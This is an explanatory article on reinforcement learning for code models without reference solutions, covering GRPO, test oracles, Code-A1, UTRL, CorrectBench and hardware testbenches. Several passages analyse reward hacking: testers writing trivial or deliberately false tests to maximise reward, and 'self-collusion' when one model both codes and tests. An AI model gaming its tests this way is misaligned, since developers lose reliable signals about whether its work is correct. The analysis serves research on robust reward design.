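# Training code models without reference solutions: can agreement among samples or execution checks replace them?

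## What a reference solution supplies to a code-training loop

Developers commonly teach language models to program by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a computer runs the attempts against tests, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The tests usually come from people or from a reference solution, which is a program for the task that someone accepted as correct before training started. Both are expensive to collect. A language model can also write tests, so it could write both the programs and the tests and be trained on the results of running them against each other. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can improve this way when nobody has checked that any of the programs or tests are correct.

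### Learning from test results

In each training step, the coder (the model, or the role of a model, that writes programs) receives a task and samples several programs for it. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs each program on the tests, and a fixed rule converts the results into a numerical reward. Under the standard rule that Fan and colleagues describe, a program receives 1 if it passes every trusted test and 0 otherwise. Trusted tests are tests whose expected outputs someone accepted as correct before training started. Other loops use the share of tests passed as the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward programs more probable and low-reward programs less so.

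The size of each adjustment depends on a quantity called the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular way to compute it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), while training a model of 7 billion parameters (7B) on mathematics. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of about the same size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each sample with its siblings:

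A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one program, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the programs sampled for the same task. Suppose the coder writes eight programs and two of them pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every r equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the computation used to generate them.

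Such groups are common. A model that solves a task 90% of the time will get eight out of eight samples right 43% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training a 32B model on mathematics, reports that fully solved prompts become more common as training goes on. It keeps sampling and discards every prompt on which the answers are all right or all wrong. Adding this filter, as the last of several changes, raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The filter can require many samples on hard or easy tasks. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that seeing at least one success and one failure takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples, where p is the chance of success. That is 3 samples at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01.

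The formula uses only the rewards, so a wrong reward moves the model as far as a right one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all the samples are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the advantages large. If only one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size. If it passed only because a faulty test contains the same mistake, that advantage pushes the model towards the mistake.

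A faulty test that every program fails does less harm than one that some programs pass. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a test that every program fails shrinks all the rewards by the same factor and leaves the advantages unchanged. If a program must pass every test to earn a reward, the whole group gets zero and provides no training signal.

### Why the expected output is the hard half

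*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into a setup, an input and an oracle that judges the resulting behaviour. A short, self-contained function needs little setup, and the oracle is often just an expected output, which is the result a program must give on that input to pass the test. For example, a test for the task "round a number to the nearest whole number, with halves going up" might be `nearest(2.5) == 3`, where the input is 2.5 and the expected output is 3.

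A script can easily generate thousands of test inputs, but to write the expected output for any of them, someone has to solve the task for at least that input. If a model writes both the program and the test, it may make the same mistake in both.

Models are rather bad at this. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the tests that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote before any further training. Its test accuracy was 27.71%, where an accurate test is one that runs and passes on the original code. The same model scored 83.69% at writing programs for HumanEval+, a standard set of programming problems. The tests came from a different benchmark, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide. Still, a loop that trusted this model's tests would be grading programs mostly with inaccurate ones.

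Software engineers faced the problem of checking outputs without known answers long before language models. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs written to find an answer that nobody has yet. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats this as one case of the test oracle problem, which is how to distinguish desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The survey observes that nearly four decades of work on generating inputs had brought many advances, but none that settled what the outputs should be. When no specification or other automated source is good enough, a human who knows what the software is for has to judge the outputs.

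Barr and colleagues also give definitions that apply well to code training. They define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has outside trivial cases. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, an oracle cannot be both.

### The three jobs

A reference solution is the closest thing a training loop has to ground truth, and its most obvious use is to supply expected outputs. If it returns 3 for the input 2.5, that pair is a complete test. The tester (the model, or the role of a model, that writes tests) then only has to produce inputs.

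If the tester predicts outputs, the loop can use the reference solution to discard invalid tests. Suppose the tester writes `nearest(2.5) == 2`. The reference solution fails this test, so the loop drops or corrects the test before it affects any program's reward.

The remaining job, which is easier to overlook, is to separate correct programs from wrong ones so that the loop can score the tester. A good tester writes tests that faulty programs fail, but a failed test doesn't show that the program is faulty. Liang and colleagues note that the fault may instead lie in the test, the environment, or somebody's reading of the requirement. A tester could also exploit a reward for every failure by writing impossible tests, or a reward for every pass by writing trivial ones, so its reward has to depend on which programs are actually wrong.

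Wang and colleagues check generated tests against reference solutions. They list this dependence as a limitation and suggest relaxing it through consensus among code samples or execution-based validation. Such dependence is common but not always visible. Liang and colleagues give the example of PyTester, a trained tester that needs only a description and a function signature when in use, although its training rewards came from running reference programs. They argue that calling such a system "code-free" would hide this dependency.

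People trust the reference solution, but it can be misleading. For example, a task might ask for records in date order without specifying how to order records that share a date. If the reference solution happens to keep those records in their original order, tests that use its output as the expected answer will reject correct programs that order them differently.

Running the candidate program can't replace a reference solution, because it shows only what the program does, and the loop needs the output that the task calls for. Python's built-in `round` returns 2 for 2.5, since it rounds halves to the nearest even number. If the task calls for 3 and the loop runs a candidate built on `round` and records its 2 as the expected output, the candidate passes automatically and the test hides the bug. Liang and colleagues warn against this kind of repair, in which the program's own output replaces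 an expected value. A description that a model writes from buggy code also carries the bug, so the bug can reach the next test generator even if that generator receives only the description.

### Measures for tests and programs

A test is *valid* if a correct program passes it. `nearest(2.5) == 3` is valid and `nearest(2.5) == 2` is invalid. *Discriminative power* is how well a test separates correct programs from faulty ones. `nearest(1.2) == 1` is valid but weak, because the faulty program built on `round` passes it too. The extreme case is `assert True`, Fan and colleagues' example of a trivial test, which every program passes, whether correct or faulty. In the older vocabulary, it is a complete but unsound oracle.

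Human-written tests can also be weak. Wang and colleagues describe a task that asks for all the distinct triples in a list that add up to a target. One sampled program skipped repeated values when choosing the first number of a triple but not the other two. It passed all eight human-written tests, even though it returns the same triple more than once for a list such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

The usual measure of discriminative power is the *mutation score*, the share of deliberately altered copies of a program that a test catches. For example, the correct program `nearest(x)`, which returns `floor(x + 0.5)`, could have three altered copies: one changes the plus to a minus, one changes it to a multiplication sign, and one changes 0.5 to 0.4. The test `nearest(1.2) == 1` catches the first two and scores 2/3, while `nearest(2.5) == 3` catches all three and scores 1.

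The mutation score means little unless the tests are valid, since a test that every program fails also catches every altered copy. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply test accuracy by mutation score, so a tester that neglects either one does poorly on the combined measure.

For programs the standard measures are *pass@1*, the chance that one sampled program is correct, and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k is. A coder that solves a task on one attempt in five has a pass@1 of 0.2 and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@5 of 0.67. (Confusingly, Wang and colleagues also use the label pass@k for the accuracy of generated tests.)

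*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised its 7B model's accuracy under majority voting but did not raise pass@k. The training seems to have made right answers more frequent among those the model could already produce, and to have added few new ones. This happened even with a reward model trained on known answers, so a higher pass@1 alone is not enough to show that a loop without known answers has given a model new abilities.

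### One table, two readings

A *passing matrix* is a table of sampled programs against tests, with 1 where the program passes and 0 where it fails. Here is one for the rounding task, with three programs and three tests:

| Program | `nearest(1.2) == 1` | `nearest(2.5) == 3` | `nearest(2.5) == 2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, using `floor(x + 0.5)` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, using `round(x)` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, also using `round(x)` | 1 | 0 | 1 |

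A reference solution adds one row that people already trust. That row would be 1, 1, 0, the same as program A's, which would settle the question in A's favor and show that the last test is wrong. Trusted tests would add columns instead, and a trusted column for the input 2.5 would settle the question just as well.

Without either, the numbers fit two readings. Either A is correct and the last test is invalid, or B and C are correct and the middle test is invalid. Under the first reading, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, and GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.41 and B and C −0.71 each. Under the second, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, and each advantage changes sign, so the update has the same size but points in the opposite direction.

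A loop without a reference solution therefore needs a *selector*, a rule that uses the passing matrix to pick which programs and tests to treat as correct. A selector that goes by majority would choose B and C here, along with the invalid test. This is a *shared error*, in which many samples make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong result.

### Agreement and execution as substitutes

One family of substitutes uses *consensus*, meaning agreement among sampled answers or programs, as a stand-in for correctness. A winning answer that is then treated as correct in training is a *pseudo-label*. Barr and colleagues trace consensus back to pseudo-oracles, where testers compare a program with a second version written by a different team, and to N-version programming, where several versions run in parallel and vote.

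Both of those depend on the versions failing independently. If five versions are each independently wrong one time in five, a majority of them is wrong less than 6% of the time. If they all fail on the same occasions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and voting doesn't help. Samples from a single model share the same training, and Liang and colleagues caution that shared models and context can correlate errors.

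The other family checks programs by running them. The simplest check is whether the program crashes. A more ambitious one tests a metamorphic relation, which must hold between several runs of the same program. If a program p computes the exponential function, for example, p(0.3) × p(−0.3) must equal 1, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either factor. Such checks can expose errors, but they are partial, because a program that returns 1 for every input also satisfies the relation.

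Fan and colleagues consider execution a more objective guide than agreement among a model's own samples, which can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong. They add that wrong programs often pass tests that a model writes for itself, so execution is only as informative as the tests used.

Most systems combine agreement among samples with execution checks. *ZeroCoder*, which uses models from 1.5B to 7B parameters, runs every sampled program on every sampled test and then applies a consensus rule to the resulting matrix. ConVerTest also combines the two methods, and Liang and colleagues describe it as needing no pre-existing reference program. In such systems, execution fills in the matrix and agreement determines which rows are trusted. Agreement can still select the wrong programs when every cell is accurate, as it does in the rounding table.

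## Code-A1 and the check of generated tests against a reference solution

Code-A1 trains a coder and a tester against each other. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when its tests make those programs fail. Both start as copies of the same open programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, and Wang and colleagues trained pairs at 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The generated tests replace fixed test suites, which they consider too small and rigid to keep up with an improving coder, but the method still needs a reference solution for every question.

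### One training step

For each question, the coder samples eight programs. For each program, the tester receives the question and the code, labeled "Buggy Code" whether or not it contains a bug, and writes eight suites of five tests. This gives 64 suites and 320 tests per question. Each test is a Python assertion such as `assert nearest(2.5) == 3`, which a parser can split into a function call and an expected output.

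Next, the loop runs every call on the reference solution. A test is valid if the call runs without an error, does not repeat another test in the suite, and comes with the output that the reference solution returns. The loop discards tests that crash or repeat another test. A wrong expected output lowers the tester's reward, but the loop keeps the test and replaces the output with the reference solution's return value, so the coder is never tested against the tester's wrong outputs.

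Finally, the loop runs each program on the suites that the tester wrote for it and on Wang and colleagues' "Mistake Book", a store of tests that past programs failed. A test enters the store when a program fails it. Each further failure raises the test's count, each pass lowers it, and the test is removed when the count reaches zero. The 9,688 training questions come from the dataset introduced in *KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One pass through them in batches of 256 takes 37 steps, so the store first has an effect at step 38, when questions start to repeat. The full run is three passes, or 111 steps.

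### The two rewards

Let P_new be the share of new tests that a program passes, and P_old the share of stored failures that it passes. The rewards are:

coder reward = (P_old + P_new) / 2

tester reward = α × V + (1 − α) × D, where D = (P_old − P_new + 1) / 2

V is the fraction of tests in the suite that are valid, D measures how hard the suite is compared with the stored failures, and α sets the balance between them. The main runs use α = 0.5. If a question has no stored failures yet, the coder's reward is P_new and D is 1 − P_new. The coder's P_new is averaged over its eight suites, while the tester gets a separate reward for each suite.

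If a program passes 60% of the stored failures and four of the five tests in a fully valid new suite, D is 0.4 and the tester's reward is 0.7. If the program had passed only one of the five, D would be 0.7 and the reward would be 0.85. GRPO compares each suite with the other seven for the same program. To balance the two models' training, the tester learns from only one such group per question, the one whose rewards vary most.

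The formulas also give a reason to use two models. With a fully valid suite and no stored failures, the coder's and tester's rewards add up to 1 + P_new/2. A single model in both roles would therefore earn the most reward when its programs pass every test, which it could ensure by writing trivial tests. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion. They expect it when the model can read the program it is testing, so self-play systems usually show the tester only the question, which makes the tests more generic. A separate tester can safely read the program because it gains nothing from the coder's success. A reference solution would not prevent self-collusion, because it passes trivial tests too.

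The sum probably overstates the danger. GRPO compares test suites only with other test suites, so an easy suite still scores below a harder one for the same program. Wang and colleagues did not train a model that could read its own programs while testing them, so their experiments do not measure how strong the effect is.

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, describe a very similar failure, which they call permissiveness collapse. Their system, CoVer, addresses it while training a single 7B or 14B model to write both programs and tests. A test earns a reward only if programs that pass it also tend to pass more of the trusted tests than programs that fail it, so a test that every program passes earns nothing. This remedy depends on having trusted tests.

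### Results

Wang and colleagues compare Code-A1 with two other ways of training the same coder. One uses the dataset's own trusted tests. In the other, self-play, a single model writes both programs and tests but sees only the question when it writes the tests. The scores below are average pass rates on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, with 32 samples per task.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
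| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Trusted tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 comes first at every size, but at 7B its lead is 0.35 points over trusted tests and 0.33 over self-play. Its largest lead over trusted tests on any one benchmark at that size is 0.53 points on HumanEval+, less than one of that benchmark's 164 problems. Sampling 32 programs per task reduces the noise in measuring one trained model, but it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, which the paper doesn't report. The 7B result is good evidence that generated tests can match trusted ones when they are checked against a reference solution, but weak evidence that they are better.

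The testers improved more clearly. On the combined measure, test accuracy times mutation score, the 7B tester rose from 14.72 to 19.74, and the trained 3B tester reached 15.29, above the untrained 7B model. Self-play scored slightly lower, with 19.52 at 7B and 15.09 at 3B, and Code-A1's lead came from test accuracy. The self-play testers had higher mutation scores over five samples at all three sizes (55.57 against 53.14 at 7B), even though Code-A1 lets its tester read the program to make the tests better at catching bugs.

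Even so, only 36.79% of the trained 7B tester's tests were accurate on the first sample. The test benchmark's real-world functions may be harder than the training questions, but the tester is still far too inaccurate to use without a check.

### How much the reference solution contributed

None of these comparisons shows what happens without a reference solution. Even the self-play baseline appears to have used the same validation and corrected outputs as Code-A1. According to the appendix, self-play samples eight programs and eight test suites, runs every program against every suite, and then follows the Code-A1 design for the remaining steps. The settings also list the same reward code and the same α. Self-play therefore seems to have differed mainly in which model wrote the tests and what the tester could see.

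The ablations, all at 1.5B, address the question more directly. In one, the tester wrote only function calls, and the reference solution supplied every expected output. The coder's average barely changed, from 56.95 to 56.59. The tester's accuracy over five samples fell from 27.05% to 11.18%, below the untrained model's 16.29%, and its combined score fell from 7.14 to 2.43. So the tester learned to predict outputs only because its reward depended on them, while the coder did almost as well without those predictions. That makes sense, since the loop had already been correcting them. In a loop with no reference solution, the coder would have to learn from the tester's uncorrected predictions.

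Other ablations hurt the coder more. Its average fell to 55.78 without the store of past failures and to 55.00 when the tester could not read the program, which is lower than the self-play model's 55.88 under the same restriction. Splitting the roles therefore seems to help mainly because it lets the tester read the program.

At α = 1, the tester drifted towards trivial tests. At α = 0, where the tester got no reward for validity, training became unstable and the combined score ended at 3.94. The loop was still correcting wrong outputs in that run, so removing the validity reward alone caused the damage.

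Wang and colleagues also froze tests from several 1.5B testers and trained a new coder on each set. The coder scored 55.40 with tests from the untrained tester, which is accurate about 18% of the time, compared with 56.23 with trusted tests and 56.75 with tests from the Code-A1 tester. The paper does not specify whether the reference solution corrected the untrained tester's tests before they were used for training. If it didn't, a coder can learn a lot from very poor tests, but if it did, the result provides little evidence about the tester's predictions.

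Wang and colleagues describe the trusted tests as human-annotated, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the tests and the reference solutions in KodCode. So the eight tests in the earlier example of the missed duplicate triples are probably machine-written. Xu and colleagues kept a question only if the solution passed its tests and the tests exercised every branch of the code. If a pair failed, GPT-4o wrote a new solution and new tests from scratch, up to ten times.

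To estimate how often a wrong solution and a wrong test agree, Xu and colleagues ran the same procedure on questions that already had trusted tests. The procedure kept 80 of 90 questions from the MBPP benchmark, and 78 of those solutions were correct after a manual review of ambiguous cases. It kept 190 of 381 questions from LiveCodeBench, and 189 of those solutions were correct. These error rates are low, but Code-A1 trained on the questions labelled hard, where fewer than a third of GPT-4o's attempts had passed their own tests and a wrong solution is more likely to agree with a wrong test by chance.

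Code-A1 therefore already depends on agreement between a program and its tests. A stronger model established that agreement once, before training, and Code-A1's own models had no influence on it.

### Removing the reference on paper

The published formulas allow a rough calculation of what would happen if the reference solution were removed without a replacement. No experiment backs this calculation, since nobody has reported training Code-A1 this way.

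Suppose that α = 0.5 and there are no stored failures, as is the case throughout the first 37 steps, and that the tester picks inputs on which half of the coder's programs return the right result. The rewards below are averages over programs because each suite runs on only one program.

| Expected output in the test | Reference check in place | "Valid" means only "runs without error" |
|---|---|---|
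| Correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False, and no program returns it | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A correct test scores the full 0.5 for validity and half of the other 0.5 for difficulty, for a total of 0.75. With the reference check, a test with a false expected output scores nothing for validity. The loop then corrects the test, so half the programs pass it and the total is 0.25. Without the check, the false test scores 0.5 for validity because it runs and 0.5 for difficulty because every program fails it. The tester therefore gets its maximum reward of 1 by writing false tests.

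Such tests take no skill to write, and `nearest(2.5) == -1` would be enough. The tester would also discover them quickly, since most of its tests are inaccurate before training begins. If the program is correct, a valid suite receives a reward of 0.5 and a false one receives 1.0, so a single false suite among eight would get the maximum advantage, +2.65.

Adjusting α does not help. Both kinds of test now count as fully valid, so the false one still earns (1 − α)/2 more for any α below 1. At α = 1, the tester gains nothing by writing anything harder than trivial tests. Stored failures narrow the gap but do not close it. If the program passes half of them, the false suite earns 0.875 and the correct one 0.75. The store would also fill up with false tests, because a test that no program passes is never removed, and the loop retrieves the tests with the highest failure counts first. The coder's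 rewards would shrink towards zero for good and bad programs alike, until they no longer differed and the coder stopped learning.

Separating the coder from the tester addresses tests that are too easy, but not tests that are incorrect. It arguably increases the incentive to write incorrect tests, since a tester that isn't rewarded for the coder's success faces no penalty when every program fails. In Code-A1, the check against the reference solution is the only safeguard against such tests.

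### The same check in other systems

Other systems that reward a tester for breaking programs have the same safeguard. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) train 3B and 7B testers in *ATGen*, and reward a test that makes a program fail only if the test's expected output matches that of a known correct program. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, warn that rewards that ignore validity invite reward hacking, where the model collects reward without doing the intended job. They first reward a test for agreeing with the reference solution. Once about 75% of tests do, they reward only tests that the reference solution passes and a particular wrong program fails. When they started with the second reward, their 1.5B model had almost nothing to learn from because its tests so rarely met both conditions.

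That system also lets a single model, at 1.5B or 7B parameters, read its own programs while writing tests, which Wang and colleagues consider unsafe. Collusion would not increase the reward, because a trivial test receives none in the second stage and the coder is rewarded only on the dataset's trusted tests, not on the generated ones.

UTRL is closer to Code-A1, with separate coder and tester models that take turns to train. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) rewards the tester for telling the coder's programs apart from the reference solution. UTRL first drops every test that the reference solution fails. One part of the tester's reward is then the share of sampled programs that fail at least one remaining test, so it is 0.667 if four of six do. A second part rewards the number of valid tests, with a minimum suite size so that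 the tester cannot score well by writing one safe test. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. Unlike Code-A1, UTRL discards tests with wrong expected outputs instead of correcting them, and its tester sees only the question.

UTRL trained Qwen3-4B as both coder and test generator on 15,249 pairs of questions and reference solutions. The coder solved 15.3% of 945 competition problems on the first attempt. The same model reached 15.9% when trained on trusted tests and stayed below 12% when trained on tests by GPT-4o. As in Code-A1, generated tests came very close to trusted ones when a reference solution filtered them.

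Lee and colleagues present UTRL's ability to train without trusted tests as an advantage over CURE, which needs such tests but not reference solutions. The advantage is real, since many datasets contain solutions and few tests, but Liang and colleagues still classify UTRL as a method that "retains a reference dependency". Without the filter, UTRL's reward would be even easier to exploit than Code-A1's. One failed test is enough to count a program as detected, so a suite with a single false test would earn the maximum detection reward.

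*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) relies on the reference solution most openly. A model reads the question and writes two programs, one that generates test inputs and one that checks whether an input obeys the question's limits, for example that a list has at most 50 items. The reference solution then runs on the inputs that pass this check, which removes those that have no solution or take too long. Its results become the expected outputs, so no model has to predict them. This method matches the Code-A1 ablation without predicted outputs, and suits anyone who wants a better coder but doesn't need a trained tester.

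Ye and colleagues obtained enough tests for 95% of the questions with the best test-writing model they tried. These tests caught 93% of a set of faulty programs, more than the dataset's original tests did. About 4,000 of the original questions had five or fewer tests. Training 7B coders on the new tests improved their benchmark scores by about 3–5%. The framework is fully automatic only for questions that come with a solution.

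### What the proposed substitutes leave open

For domains without reference solutions, Wang and colleagues mention consensus and execution-based validation in a single sentence and do not specify how either would work.

Using consensus would require changes to Code-A1's loop. Code-A1 runs each test suite only on the program it was written for, so most of its passing matrix is empty and cannot show whether programs agree. Filling the matrix for one question would take 2,560 runs instead of 320. That is practical for short functions, and ZeroCoder does fill the whole matrix. The tests would also have to remain useful on programs other than the one they target.

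"Execution-based validation" could mean that the test runs without an error, in which case the calculation above applies. It could also mean that the loop runs one of its own programs and uses the result as the expected output. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested a version of this with Qwen3-4B-Base. They fine-tuned the model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote short specifications with programs to implement them, and trained on predicting the programs' outputs from the specifications alone. In the first round, the program's output followed the misreading on all 431 relevant tasks they could check. After three rounds of training, the model answered correctly on at most 3% of samples for test questions where the two readings differ.

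When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the program instead, that share rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs. Chauhan and colleagues note that the first result is close to true by construction, because they had taught the model to write such programs. They call the second an upper bound, because they knew the copy was free of the mistake. Without a reference solution, there would be no way to tell which of the loop's programs to trust.

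Correct expected outputs were not always enough, either. A second planted mistake made the model count "the k-th smallest" from zero. In one run, the clean copy's program gave the right answer on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the model being trained almost never produced that answer. The loop kept only tasks that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so it discarded nearly all the tasks that could have corrected the mistake.

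## Hardware design and repository work, where no single trusted reference exists

Code-A1 can check a test because every training question comes with a trusted solution, and the training loop treats that solution's output as the only acceptable one. Outside short exercises, there is often no single trusted solution. An engineer designing a new circuit may have only a description of what it should do, so there is no trusted design to run a test on. A programmer fixing a bug in a large project can use the fix that the maintainers eventually merged as a reference, but other fixes may be just as good, and a test that fits the merged one may reject them. Training needs a substitute for the reference in the first case and a way to limit reliance on it in the second.

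### Silver references for hardware

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog and simulate each design before it is manufactured. The simulation needs a testbench, which has a driver that feeds signals into the design and a checker that verifies its output signals. Tools have long been able to generate random input signals, but people still had to supply the expected outputs, which is the test oracle problem again.

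*AutoBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write both parts from a description of the circuit. The checker is a Python program that computes what an ideal design would output. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of program a *silver reference*, a second implementation of the same description, written by a model and used as the oracle because no trusted "golden" reference is available.

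AutoBench has two safeguards against repeating the design's mistakes. The model never sees the design while it writes the testbench, and the checker is written in Python because a different style of programming makes the checker less likely to contain the same error as the design. The system repairs syntax errors but does not try to repair wrong expected outputs because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, there is nothing to check them against.

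One of their example tasks shows the difficulty. The circuit has 100 inputs, and one of its outputs is the XOR of all of them. A 100-input XOR gate outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. With two inputs, this is the same as "exactly one input is 1", and a model could easily carry that rule over to the larger gate, where it is wrong. Suppose that the testbench sets three inputs to 1:

| Design's rule | Checker's rule | Design outputs | Checker expects | Result | What is faulty |
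|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number | Exactly one | 1 | 0 | Mismatch | The checker |
| Exactly one | Odd number | 0 | 1 | Mismatch | The design |
| Exactly one | Exactly one | 0 | 0 | Match | Both |

In the first two rows, the loop shows only that the design and the checker disagree. A golden reference would output 1 and show which one is wrong, but a silver reference is itself one of the two that disagree. The last row is worse because the shared error produces no mismatch, so the faulty design passes.

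### Asking twenty more designs

*CorrectBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up system, uses additional designs to check the testbench. It has GPT-4o write 20 more designs from the same description and simulates them all with the testbench. The results form a passing matrix with one row per design and one column per scenario (a small set of related inputs). The system rejects the testbench if at least 70% of the designs disagree with the checker in any scenario, but if more than 25% of the designs match the checker in every scenario, it accepts the testbench regardless.

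The model then gets up to three attempts to correct a rejected testbench, using a list of the suspect scenarios. If those fail, the system starts again with a new testbench, up to ten times. After that, it releases the latest testbench even if it was rejected.

The rule assumes that the model's errors are fairly random, so most designs will rarely make the same mistake in the same scenario. If the checker uses the wrong XOR rule and 15 of the 20 designs use the right one, 75% disagree with the checker and the system correctly identifies it as faulty. But if six designs (30%) share the checker's mistake and match it everywhere else, the exception applies and the system accepts the faulty testbench, although the other 14 designs disagree with it. The system can also reject a correct checker, but only if at least 15 designs disagree with it in some scenario or the designs that agree there make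 mistakes elsewhere.

The rule correctly classified 88.85% of 1,560 testbenches of known quality. Qiu and colleagues chose the 70% threshold after comparing it with 50% and 100% on problems they also used to score the full system, so the result may be slightly overstated. The 100% threshold, which rejected a testbench only when every design disagreed, let too many faulty ones through. The 50% threshold was about as accurate overall as the 70% threshold but recognised fewer of the correct testbenches.

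To score the finished testbenches, they used trusted materials that the system itself never saw. A testbench had to pass a known correct design and give the same verdict as a trusted testbench on at least 80% of a set of altered designs. With GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, the shares that met this standard were:

| Circuits | Written directly | AutoBench | CorrectBench |
|---|---|---|---|
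| All 156 | 33.33% | 52.18% | 70.13% |
| 81 whose output depends only on current inputs | 53.58% | 69.14% | 84.20% |
| 75 whose output also depends on earlier inputs | 11.47% | 33.87% | 54.93% |

Most of the improvement over AutoBench came from discarding testbenches and starting again. The agreement check contributed significantly to about 27 of the circuits that CorrectBench got right, and the correction step to only 9 of those. So agreement was more useful for detecting a bad oracle than for fixing it.

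*ConfiBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) abstains in scenarios where the checker is likely to be wrong and combines several testbenches to make up for the lost coverage, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026). *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) reports that this raised the pass rate to 72.22%, about two points above CorrectBench. Abstaining helps avoid rejecting correct designs because the checker expects the wrong behavior, but a model-written design is presumably also likely to be wrong in the scenarios that are skipped.

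### How much a golden reference adds

Huang and colleagues compared their own system, STG, with a ConfiBench-style system in which a model writes the testbenches. STG generates inputs from fixed templates and requires a golden reference, whose outputs it compares with the design's. The ConfiBench-style system used GPT-OSS-120B with up to five rounds of refinement. On 3,046 designs already known to be correct or faulty, the model-written testbenches gave the right verdict about 91% of the time and STG about 98%. STG alone was right in 236 cases, and in 193 of these the model-written testbench had passed a faulty design.

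That gap can't be attributed to the golden reference alone, because STG also tries inputs more systematically. A faulty design can pass because the inputs are too weak to expose the fault or because the oracle shares the design's error.

Huang and colleagues also used the golden references to select training data. They collected Verilog answers from GPT-OSS-120B, kept those that matched the references, and fine-tuned smaller models on the resulting 43,000 examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's pass@1 on the VerilogEval benchmark rose from 33.6% to 70.5%. They describe how STG could use a silver reference instead, which would make the oracle less reliable, but they did not measure how much worse the training data would be.

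Huang and colleagues found that some of VerilogEval's trusted testbenches failed correct designs. These testbenches changed the inputs and checked the outputs on the same clock edge, in no fixed order, so they sometimes compared a new input with an old reference output. Adding a short delay fixed the problem.

The reference can also come from a different language. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) has a model write a program in a high-level language from the description, then checks the Verilog against it. This is still a silver reference, although models write such programs more reliably than they write Verilog. *CorrectHDL* (2025) uses a conventional compiler to turn an existing C or C++ program into hardware, which can serve as a golden reference for a more efficient design that the model writes. This makes the check reliable again, provided the original program can be trusted. *CorrectRTL* (2026)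 notes that when a new design has only a written description, a complete testbench or reference model becomes harder to generate as the design grows.

### References that are one answer among many

Tests that follow one reference can be too strict, as in the earlier example of records that share a date. Tests can also be too lenient. The survey by Liang and colleagues gives the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A program that also rearranges the original list will pass a test that checks only the order of the result.

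Tests should reject almost no legal programs and catch almost all faulty ones, so both rates need to be measured. Checking the tests against a single reference estimates the rejection rate for legal programs from just one program. If that program passes, the measured rate is zero, even if the tests reject every other legal program.

Such tests can distort training even when every sampled program is correct. Suppose the coder writes eight correct sorting programs, and six happen to order ties as the reference does. Under the pass-or-fail reward, those six get a GRPO advantage of +0.58 each and the other two get −1.73 each. The update moves the model towards an accidental feature of the reference, and it penalises each program without that feature more strongly than it rewards each program with it.

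*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with panels of programs. Its benchmark has 300 tasks in six programming languages, drawn from 17 sources and including bug fixes in large repositories, programming contests and performance work. Each task comes with ten programs: the reference, four valid alternatives and five invalid ones.

Each task has a panel of five valid and five invalid programs, chosen from attempts by coding agents of varying ability. An attempt counted as valid if it passed all of the task's existing tests and invalid if it failed any. The valid programs were chosen to differ in code structure, and the invalid ones to fail different tests or be written differently. The agent being evaluated sees the task but not the panel. The agent succeeds fully only if its tests fail on the original, unfixed program, accept every valid program and reject every invalid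 one.

The table gives results for four of the fourteen configurations tried. "Fits the reference" means the tests fail on the original program and pass on the reference.

| Model | Fits the reference | Valid alternatives accepted | Invalid programs rejected | Whole panel right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.67% | 72.67% | 79.33% | 28.00% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.67% | 77.00% | 66.00% | 23.67% |
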